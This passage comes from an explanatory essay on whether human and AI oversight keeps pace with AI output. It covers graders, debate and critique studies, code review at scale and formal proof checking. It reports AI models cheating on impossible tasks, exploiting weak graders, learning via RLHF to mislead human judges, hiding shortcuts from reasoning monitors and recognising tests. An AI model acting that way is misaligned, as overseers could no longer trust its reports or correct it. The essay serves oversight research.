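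Such deliberate cheating was rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but most of it came from unfinished work that the visible tests missed. Adding tests of combined features sometimes helped, cutting the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 in one comparison, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. More capable models generally had smaller gaps because their programs passed more of the hidden tests, an improvement that the visible tests could no longer measure.

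### Patches that maintainers would reject

Even hidden tests leave out much of what a software project needs. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR counted a 34% approval rate for a model as 50% of the human standard.

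After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test pass rates. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the bug or broke other parts of the code.

These patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had one attempt and could not respond to the reviewer. METR does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. Approval rates rose over time, but by 9.6 points a year less than test pass rates. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

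### Tasks with no honest solution

Another way to measure cheating is to give a model a task it cannot do honestly and see whether it fakes a solution. *Reward Hacking* summarises such tests from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and behaviour. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

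On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the newer model cheated 13.3% of the time, or 3.8% with the discouraging prompt. Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time without the prompt and 31.6% with it. The newer model was more honest and responded better to instructions, though it still cheated on one in five attempts at coding problems after a warning. Both models have since had successors. The rates are also weak evidence about normal work, where an honest solution is usually available, but they matter to an overseer who doesn't know in advance which requests are impossible.

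### Whether real ability kept up

In these studies, apparent quality rose faster than real ability, but real ability often rose too. The balance differed between code and open-ended answers. Newer and more capable models wrote programs that passed more hidden tests and patches that more maintainers would accept, although visible tests exaggerated their progress. In the medical experiments, models mostly got better at covering what a rubric listed. HealthBench scores rose, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and judges who worked without one found more errors. The longer models trained with a weak grader, the more of their score increase reflected apparent rather than real improvement.

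This evidence counts against the premise that training and oversight need equally accurate grades. Over 200 steps, training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader produced most of the HealthBench gain that training with a much better grader did, although the panel unanimously rejected at least 39% of what GPT-4o-mini newly credited. A grader that makes so many mistakes is too unreliable to approve medical advice. But training needs more accurate grades as it continues, because the model runs out of improvements that the grader can recognise and starts exploiting the grader's mistakes. Developers who want models to keep improving at open-ended work will therefore need better graders too, so the premise is closer to true for long training runs than for short ones.

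Using a good grader sparingly can also be enough for developers, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues could find the best version of their model by running the expensive grader on a fixed set of questions once every 20 steps.

In the medical run, the weak grader's approval of new progress was less reliable evidence for an overseer at the end of training than at the start. Researchers could see such problems in these studies because they had a better check that wasn't used in training: a panel, hidden tests or a human maintainer. Where the training grader is the best check available, a developer would see only the rising score, and human judges may not help if the model has learned to mislead them too.

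## How well weaker judges can check stronger models

A model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a grader that stands in for human judgment. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and the researchers compared their judgments with the correct ones.

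Training barely changed how often either model was right. After the reading model was trained with a grader designed for its task, people approved 6.0 percentage points more of its answers. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of incorrect programs that people approved rose by 18.3 points. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests people tended to write, partly because its grader consisted of the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this grader to imitate human checking.

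The models were small and the evaluators were short of time, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment is a counterexample to the premise that checking improves in step with production, because checking got worse while production did not improve. The premise might still hold if overseers get better tools. Scalable oversight research looks for methods that let a weaker overseer judge a stronger model's work, mostly by having AI help with the checking.

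### Consultancy, critique and debate

Suppose a judge must decide whether a program works but could not have written it. In *consultancy*, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask it questions before deciding. Researchers often assign the consultant an answer, which is the wrong one half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

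In *critique*, a model looks for faults in a piece of work. For example, it might report that a program crashes when given an empty list, and the judge can confirm this by running the program. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and the judge reads both sides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in the paper that introduced the six-pixel digit game. They hoped a judge could follow an argument about a problem much too hard for the judge to solve alone. Debate works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones.

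A stronger model can make the judge more or less accurate, depending on the procedure. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and so became less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy in the same study. Some of this benefit may have come from quotations, because the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge can see everything the debaters can, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge for an answer directly.

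### Rating the overseer and the overseen

To measure how oversight changes as models improve, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated it as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)).

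Players with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, chance of winning, and one rated 800 points below has about a 1% chance.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, which may grow faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies. They then plotted the game ratings against the general ones and fitted straight lines. A line's slope is the number of game points a model gains for each extra point of general ability. Let m_G be the slope for overseers and m_H the slope for the models they oversee. If both sides gain Δ general points, the overseer's lead in the game changes by

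(m_G − m_H) × Δ.

If an overseer and its opponent start level and both gain 400 general points, the result depends on how many game points each gains per general point. With slopes of 0.5 for the overseer (m_G) and 1 for its opponent (m_H), the overseer gains 200 game points and its opponent gains 400, so the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. With the slopes reversed, it would rise to 76%. Oversight can therefore get worse even if overseers improve as fast as the models they oversee, or improve if the task favors overseers.

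In Debate, where the overseer is the judge, judges with higher general ratings did better, while the debaters' general ratings made almost no difference to how often they won. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify the secret enemy among them, general ability helped both sides, but the villagers more. The slopes in these games support the premise and even suggest that checking could improve faster than evasion.

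Slopes describe what happens when both sides improve, however, and an overseer that starts far behind still has to make up the difference. Engels and colleagues estimated its chances when it starts 400 general points behind. They allowed it to work in stages, checking a slightly stronger model that then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would succeed together only 51% of the time. With the best number of stages, the estimates were:

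| Game | Overseer succeeds | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Overseen model |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate looks far better than it is because a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall as the gap in general ability grows.

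These figures are old, since Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was GPT-4o. They also assume that the fitted lines continue, although they expect skill at a game to stop improving once players have mastered it. Recchia and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the Debate result. All the judges faced questions of the same difficulty, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. As models improve, people will ask them harder questions, so judging might not get easier.

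### What a critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and tasks that were hard for the judges. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. The same model, acting separately as a critic, wrote whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the solution then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic.

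They scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. The last column below shows how many percentage points the critic added to this score:

| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
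| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The last two results are not statistically different from zero. A simpler prompt reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, so gains on the three successful pairings ranged from about 7 to 16 points. On those pairings, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggested that this kind of improvement is more valuable for training.

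Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic was involved. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution itself in 82% of its correct decisions under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead. In the successful pairings, the judges worked through the solution in at least 88% of their correct decisions under both procedures.

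All the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. This fits Leike's hunch that checking is easier than doing, although a random guess is far more likely to be right about a yes-or-no question than about a whole program. But the gap appeared in all five pairings, so it can't explain why only three benefited. An overseer needs a critic that checks solutions better than the overseer does, whether or not the critic is better at checking than at doing.

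The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rounds of argument, the judges on the successful pairings reached the same decision 94% to 99% of the time. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, a judge can work through that case, and further argument rarely changes the result. A single critique also takes less compute than a full debate. The researchers measured only the judges' decisions, so the extra rounds might still be useful for training debaters.

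With help from a stronger model acting as critic, weaker judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of the critic itself. This is encouraging if the critic is honest, but the experiment gave the critic no reason to be dishonest. If a critic deliberately left out certain flaws, the judge would probably miss them.

The experiment had only five pairings, and the three successful ones were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Elasky and colleagues did not test fuzzy tasks. They hypothesize that a critic could point out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a flaw in an experiment's design. Checking that a program fails on a given input is much easier for a judge than checking that a research plan has overlooked something important.

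### Debate with human judges

Most people who oversee AI will already have opinions about the subject. Carro and colleagues studied how such people judge AI arguments in five experiments with 507 participants. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

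Debate thus moved people towards the truth, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two claims. The best result came from combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion was riskier because, in experiments with groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

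*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, tested how well people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After debate, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were more accurate than the people themselves (78.5% against 70.1%). Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit for AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. Both models started with much higher scores than the people, which left less room for debate to improve them.

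### Confirmation bias

In these debate experiments, the judge did not know which answer the overseen model believed. Real overseers often know this, and they also know the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues recreated that situation with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model was right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was correct most of the time but not always.

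In one of their two experiments, 192 people questioned the model before deciding. These participants were 71% accurate, slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer. Some had first read arguments for both sides, which helped them when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, which the model had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who had no AI help also reached 73%.

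The participants also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Participants may have treated each detail they could confirm as support for the whole answer. For example, someone checking a surgical recommendation might confirm that the operation exists and treats the right organ, but miss that it is unsafe for this patient. More time and effort therefore don't always make checking more reliable, and can make a mistaken overseer more certain.

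Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a hopeful result from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people seemed to gain mainly by using their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't. As models learn more, the benefit should shrink even if people stay as careful.

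These experiments used old models and questions with two possible answers, and many of the suggested research questions were poor, so they don't show that better assistance would fail. They do show that experiments on oversight should compare their results with those of a judge who always accepts the model's answer, because such a judge can be highly accurate without catching any mistakes.

### Checking by peers

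Some evidence suggests that an overseer may not need a stronger model for help. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then measured how much the answer surprised the second model, using

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p),

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and p is the probability the second model gave to each one. If it gave both tokens of a two-token answer a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If it gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, which suggests that the answer may be wrong.

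On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the second model gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one in about 73% of comparisons. Using the first model's own uncertainty identified the wrong answer in about 60%, and guessing would do so in 50%. Second models similar in size to the first but from different families worked as well as much stronger ones. Their training differed, so they tended not to make the same confident mistakes.

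The signal disappeared when both models were missing the same knowledge. On open-ended trivia questions, more capable checkers did better than peers. This fits Kohli's finding that nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, and the checker was never less accurate than the model it was checking, so the experiment is evidence that models can check their peers, not that weaker models can check stronger ones. Having the second model answer the question itself often worked better than using perplexity. On school mathematics problems, disagreement between the two answers identified mistakes with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, where 0.5 is chance. But this method is of little use when only the stronger model can solve the problem.

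### Better critics and smaller checks

Critics become more capable along with the models they criticise. A 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues cite, found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise. For the premise to hold, critiques have to improve at least as fast as flaws become harder to find. Elasky and colleagues' results are encouraging here because the critics helped on the most capable pairings. Critics can also invent problems, so somebody still has to check their objections.

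People can also check work they could not have produced, if they can break it into small enough pieces. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person who tires and makes mistakes can do this reliably. One of their examples is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). If a model claims that A × B = C, the overseer can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, whatever the model does. Five such checks would miss the error at most 1 time in 32.

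Each check also gives the person a chance to make a mistake. If they carry out each check correctly 98% of the time, they have about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of completing five without a mistake, so they might reject a correct answer up to 10% of the time. With more checks, they would catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Smaller steps help only if they make each check sufficiently easier.

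This is an example of a weak overseer reliably checking work beyond its own ability. But the guarantee depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose an error. That probability is known for multiplication, and for a conference schedule in which any clash must involve at least one of a fixed list of requirements. Nobody knows it for an argument about which research direction is sound. Zhang and colleagues also tested their approach only with AI models in the role of the person.

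### When training depends on the judge

The debate experiments so far measured how accurately judges assess existing work. Recent results are mixed when models train on a judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026. In one, debate training improved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, there was less reward hacking with debate training than with ordinary AI feedback.

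*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty mathematically. Earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters already know how the judge will respond to every argument, so an honest debater can find the winning one. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's decisions, without ever seeing the correct answers. The paper gives a case in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time for as long as training lasts, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides, even if those arguments would not help either side win.

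They also studied judges who make mistakes. Suppose debaters with a perfect judge would make at most d mistakes before learning the right answers. If the judge gets k decisions wrong, the debaters' mistakes grow in proportion to k × d in the worst case. When d is 10, each wrong decision can add on the order of ten mistakes. In ordinary learning from correct and incorrect labels, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run.

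This is consistent with the finding that random errors average out, because the theory allows the judge's mistakes to come at the most damaging moments. The theory also covers only idealised debaters, and nobody has shown that language models behave like them.

Training can also remove information that overseers rely on. For example, if developers penalise a model for shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, it may learn to keep taking the shortcuts without mentioning them. An overseer who read only the reasoning could mistake this for an improvement.

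*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report for which the UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts about such risks. The report concludes that current oversight methods largely work but depend on features of today's models that developers may not preserve, such as reasoning in readable text. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some have already begun, as newer models are better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. Developers don't routinely measure many of the features that oversight depends on, so they might not notice if those features disappeared.

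### Whether checking keeps pace

A full test of the premise would follow the same tasks through several generations of models, and none of these studies did that. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of weaker and stronger models at one time, which support the premise for some tasks. On code and logic problems, the best models produced critiques that their judges could use. In Debate and Mafia, general ability helped overseers more than their opponents.

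People's own abilities grow much more slowly than those of models, so human checking can keep pace only if AI provides more and more of the help. The premise therefore depends on whether that help is trustworthy. Replies to Wentworth pointed out that an overseer can often confirm a flaw that an untrusted critic identifies, but cannot confirm that no others remain. In open-ended research, the overseer may not even be able to tell whether the critic's objections are right. The premise is most plausible for work that people can already break into checkable parts. It has the least support for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which matter most to the argument for equal slowing.

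## The cost of human review

Even with an AI critic's help, a person has to spend time deciding whether to accept a piece of work. Companies can produce more AI work by buying more computing power, but experienced reviewers take years to train. Review can therefore fall behind output even when each check is no harder than before.

### An economic model of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this difference. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) In the model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result is

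cost to check = w × t / S,

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is how long the truth about the work takes to emerge, and S is the reviewer's experience. A programmer finds out almost at once whether a program compiles, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. A long wait raises the cost even if the review takes only an hour, because the reviewer is responsible for any mistake until it comes to light. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

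Experts also charge more. Suppose t is 10 and a novice with S = 1 earns 100, so the check costs 1,000. An expert with S = 2 takes half as long, so the check costs 750 if the expert earns 150. If experts are so scarce that they earn 300, it costs 1,500.

An organisation pays for a check only if the check costs less than its "verification budget", the most the organisation is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues expect large budgets in fields such as healthcare and finance, where companies bear the cost of their own mistakes. They expect companies to use AI work without an expert check where the harm falls on many other people or is hard to trace.

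The share of AI work that people check can therefore fall even as the amount they check rises. Suppose AI can do 40 out of 100 kinds of task, and people can afford to check 35 of them, or 88%. If cheaper computing lets AI do 80 kinds of task and people can afford to check 45 of them, the share drops to 56%. It could fall further if people lose the skills needed to review. In the model, people gain experience partly through routine work, so automating junior jobs now leaves fewer expert reviewers later.

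A company can also use AI to check AI, at a cost that falls as computing gets cheaper. It can then afford to check more work, but the number of outputs checked doesn't show how many errors the checker missed. Suppose a company checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain errors. A checker that misses 10% of the errors leaves 10, while one that shares the blind spots of the system it checks and misses 60% leaves 60.

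Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones, which suggests that shared errors are common. But the model assumes these errors and doesn't measure how much damage they do. It also assumes that unchecked work contributes nothing useful, although plenty of unreviewed code works. Murray's article for MIT's business school, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs fell by about 16%. That fits the prediction about junior jobs, but doesn't show that anyone has become worse at reviewing.

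Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could make checking cheaper. They predict that checking will still fall behind because they assume AI will cut the cost of producing work faster than these tools cut the cost of reviewing it. That assumption is the point in dispute, so they explain how checking could fall behind, but their model is not evidence that it will.

### A company that doubled its output

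*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies code review at one software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
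| Changes proposed per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 at the end. The number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but by the end approved roughly twice as many without comment as before the target.

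This is direct evidence against the premise that human checking keeps pace with production. It comes from a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. The automated reviews may have made up for some of the lost human attention, but the study did not measure how many faults they caught.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, because a lot of badly broken code would probably have raised it. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so weaker checking can also keep the share low. They may also repair a fault with another change. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to propose a new feature in the same project as a bug fix. They could not tell whether a fix involved the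 same files as the AI-written change.

Reversals, like test results, are a proxy for quality, and they mostly capture faults that appear quickly. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain. The share of changes accepted is an even weaker measure, because it can stay high if reviewers become more lenient.

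### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether extra code leads to extra software. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

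The gains shrank at each stage. For developers who used every generation of AI tool up to autonomous agents, the estimated effects were:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 times |
| Proposed changes | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Proposed changes rose by roughly similar amounts in the two studies, more than doubling in both. Demirer and colleagues found that much of the gain disappeared before release, whereas He and colleagues did not measure what the extra changes achieved.

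Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work that AI has not replaced. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. If the elasticity were above 1, enough code could make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. But at 0.25, if code and human effort initially matter equally at a stage, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26% (a factor of (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26) unless people also put in more effort.

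The human work could be review, but it could also be design, coordination or deciding what to release. Their model cannot distinguish these kinds of work because it assumes that AI output is useless until a person reviews it. But the company that He and colleagues studied accepted many changes that nobody had reviewed. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

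App stores provide some evidence about the value of the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps were released, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Neither the app stores nor the release counts cover software that companies build for internal use.

### Slower use without slower models

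Suppose a team can review 50 changes a week, and a better model increases the number of changes it receives from 50 to 150. If the team accepts only the changes it has reviewed, it still accepts at most 50 a week. If it accepts all 150, it has reviewed only a third of them. The model is equally capable in both cases, and its developer can use automatic graders to train a successor without waiting for the team to clear its backlog.

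A shortage of reviewers could still slow progress on the models themselves if AI companies wait for people to review their own code, or if, as Narayanan argues, models need experience from real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has some evidence on the first possibility. It found that in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of AI use, but this difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

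The rate fell below 30% for the paper's "fleet operators", who appear to be developers running many AI agents. Their rate was about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their code already received less review than other developers' code. Code inside the leading AI companies may get more attention than open-source code. But if AI developers respond to a shortage of reviewers by reviewing less, the shortage will slow capabilities research less than it weakens oversight.

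### Proofs that a computer can check

Computers can do much of the checking in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Human referees could not read papers nearly that fast.

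About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof checker Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so it should catch this kind of error.

Checking a longer formal proof takes more computing power rather than more of a reviewer's time. When Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of code in 11 days. The mathematician Anthropic asked to examine it ran out of memory on his own computer, but he could run the check on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He didn't have to follow the proof line by line. Such a check can grade attempts during training and give an overseer strong grounds for accepting a finished proof, so training and oversight can use the same standard for formal proofs.

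In 2026, developers found a bug in Lean that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs, and Xena acknowledges that there may be others. A more common problem is that Lean can check whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not whether that statement matches what the author meant.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives an example of Lean code that appears to express this but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so the statement is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, but it has no valid proof, so somebody trying to prove it would discover the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

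OpenAI's release shows why people have to check what the Lean code states. In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The Lean code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, covers only one of the paper's corollaries, not the conjecture itself. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

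Checking a theorem's formal statement takes far less work when Lean's standard library, which experts have checked, already contains the necessary definitions. Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function whose result takes only nine lines to state formally. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI system has formally proved, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to review the statement, even though the proof itself needs no human review.

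Mathematicians had not finished these checks on OpenAI's release by 12 November, more than five weeks after it appeared. Xena had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but nobody had carried them out systematically. Checking whether formal proofs are valid has kept pace with producing them, but checking whether they prove the intended theorems has not yet done so. Formal verification also requires someone to write down exactly what counts as success, which nobody knows how to do for most fuzzy tasks.

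A correct proof may still be of little use. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the result is correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues value formal proof most when it helps mathematicians understand a subject and build on it. They therefore expect the 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, because few people doubted the theorem and the code is hard to reuse. In a project on packing spheres in eight dimensions, the team found it easier to discard an AI-written formal proof and write a better one, with AI's help, than to clean up the first.

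Leech and colleagues assessed the importance of OpenAI's results one at a time. They asked how original each was, whether it enabled further work and whether it had any practical use. Lean cannot check these qualities, and mathematicians may need years to judge them for some results.

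## Alignment research compared with capabilities research

The argument that a lack of reliable verifiers slows AI capabilities and human oversight equally assumes that alignment research is no harder to check than capabilities research. Capabilities research makes models more powerful, while alignment research tries to make them behave as people intend and to find out whether they do. Companies rely on alignment research when deciding whether to release a new model. Mathematicians can wait years to learn whether a theorem is important because little harm comes of not knowing, but a company making this decision has less time and may have far more to lose.

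### A cheap measure of capability

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and later train it to follow instructions and solve problems. After pretraining, they can measure how well it predicts text it has never seen. This measure, called pretraining loss, is the natural logarithm of the perplexity that Gorbett and Jana used to spot wrong answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after reading the first three words.

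A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.92, and raising that probability to 0.5 would reduce the loss to 0.69. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to judge the model's predictions, and a developer can repeat the test on every new model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The data covered 13 models tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that loss fell by about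 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The cause of the change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

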